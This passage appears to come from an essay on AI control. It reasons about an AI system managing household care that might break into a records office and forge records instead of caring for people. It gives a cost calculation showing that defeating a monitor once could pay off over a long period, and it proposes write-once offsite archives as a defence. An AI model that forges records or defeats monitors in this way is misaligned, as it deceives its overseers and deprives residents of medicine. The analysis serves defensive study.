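A hardened monitor could still make forging records more expensive than helping, but the system may need to defeat it only once. For example, suppose looking after 1,000 households properly costs 400,000 units a month. If breaking into the records office costs 10 million units and forging is free afterwards, the system recovers the cost of the break-in in 25 months. A system that expects to stay in control for decades would find this worthwhile.

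What happens to residents then depends mainly on whether the system values a stored score, good predicted readings or its own beliefs about how people live. The outside monitor is most likely to help residents if the system values predicted readings, because sensors it can't easily alter may give it a reason to keep the cupboards full for some time.

An accurate archive would still be useful if the loss of control were partial or temporary. People who regained control would need to know which households had gone without medicine and for how long. The records office could keep copies on write-once discs in several other towns, but it would have to start before the system had any reason to look for them.
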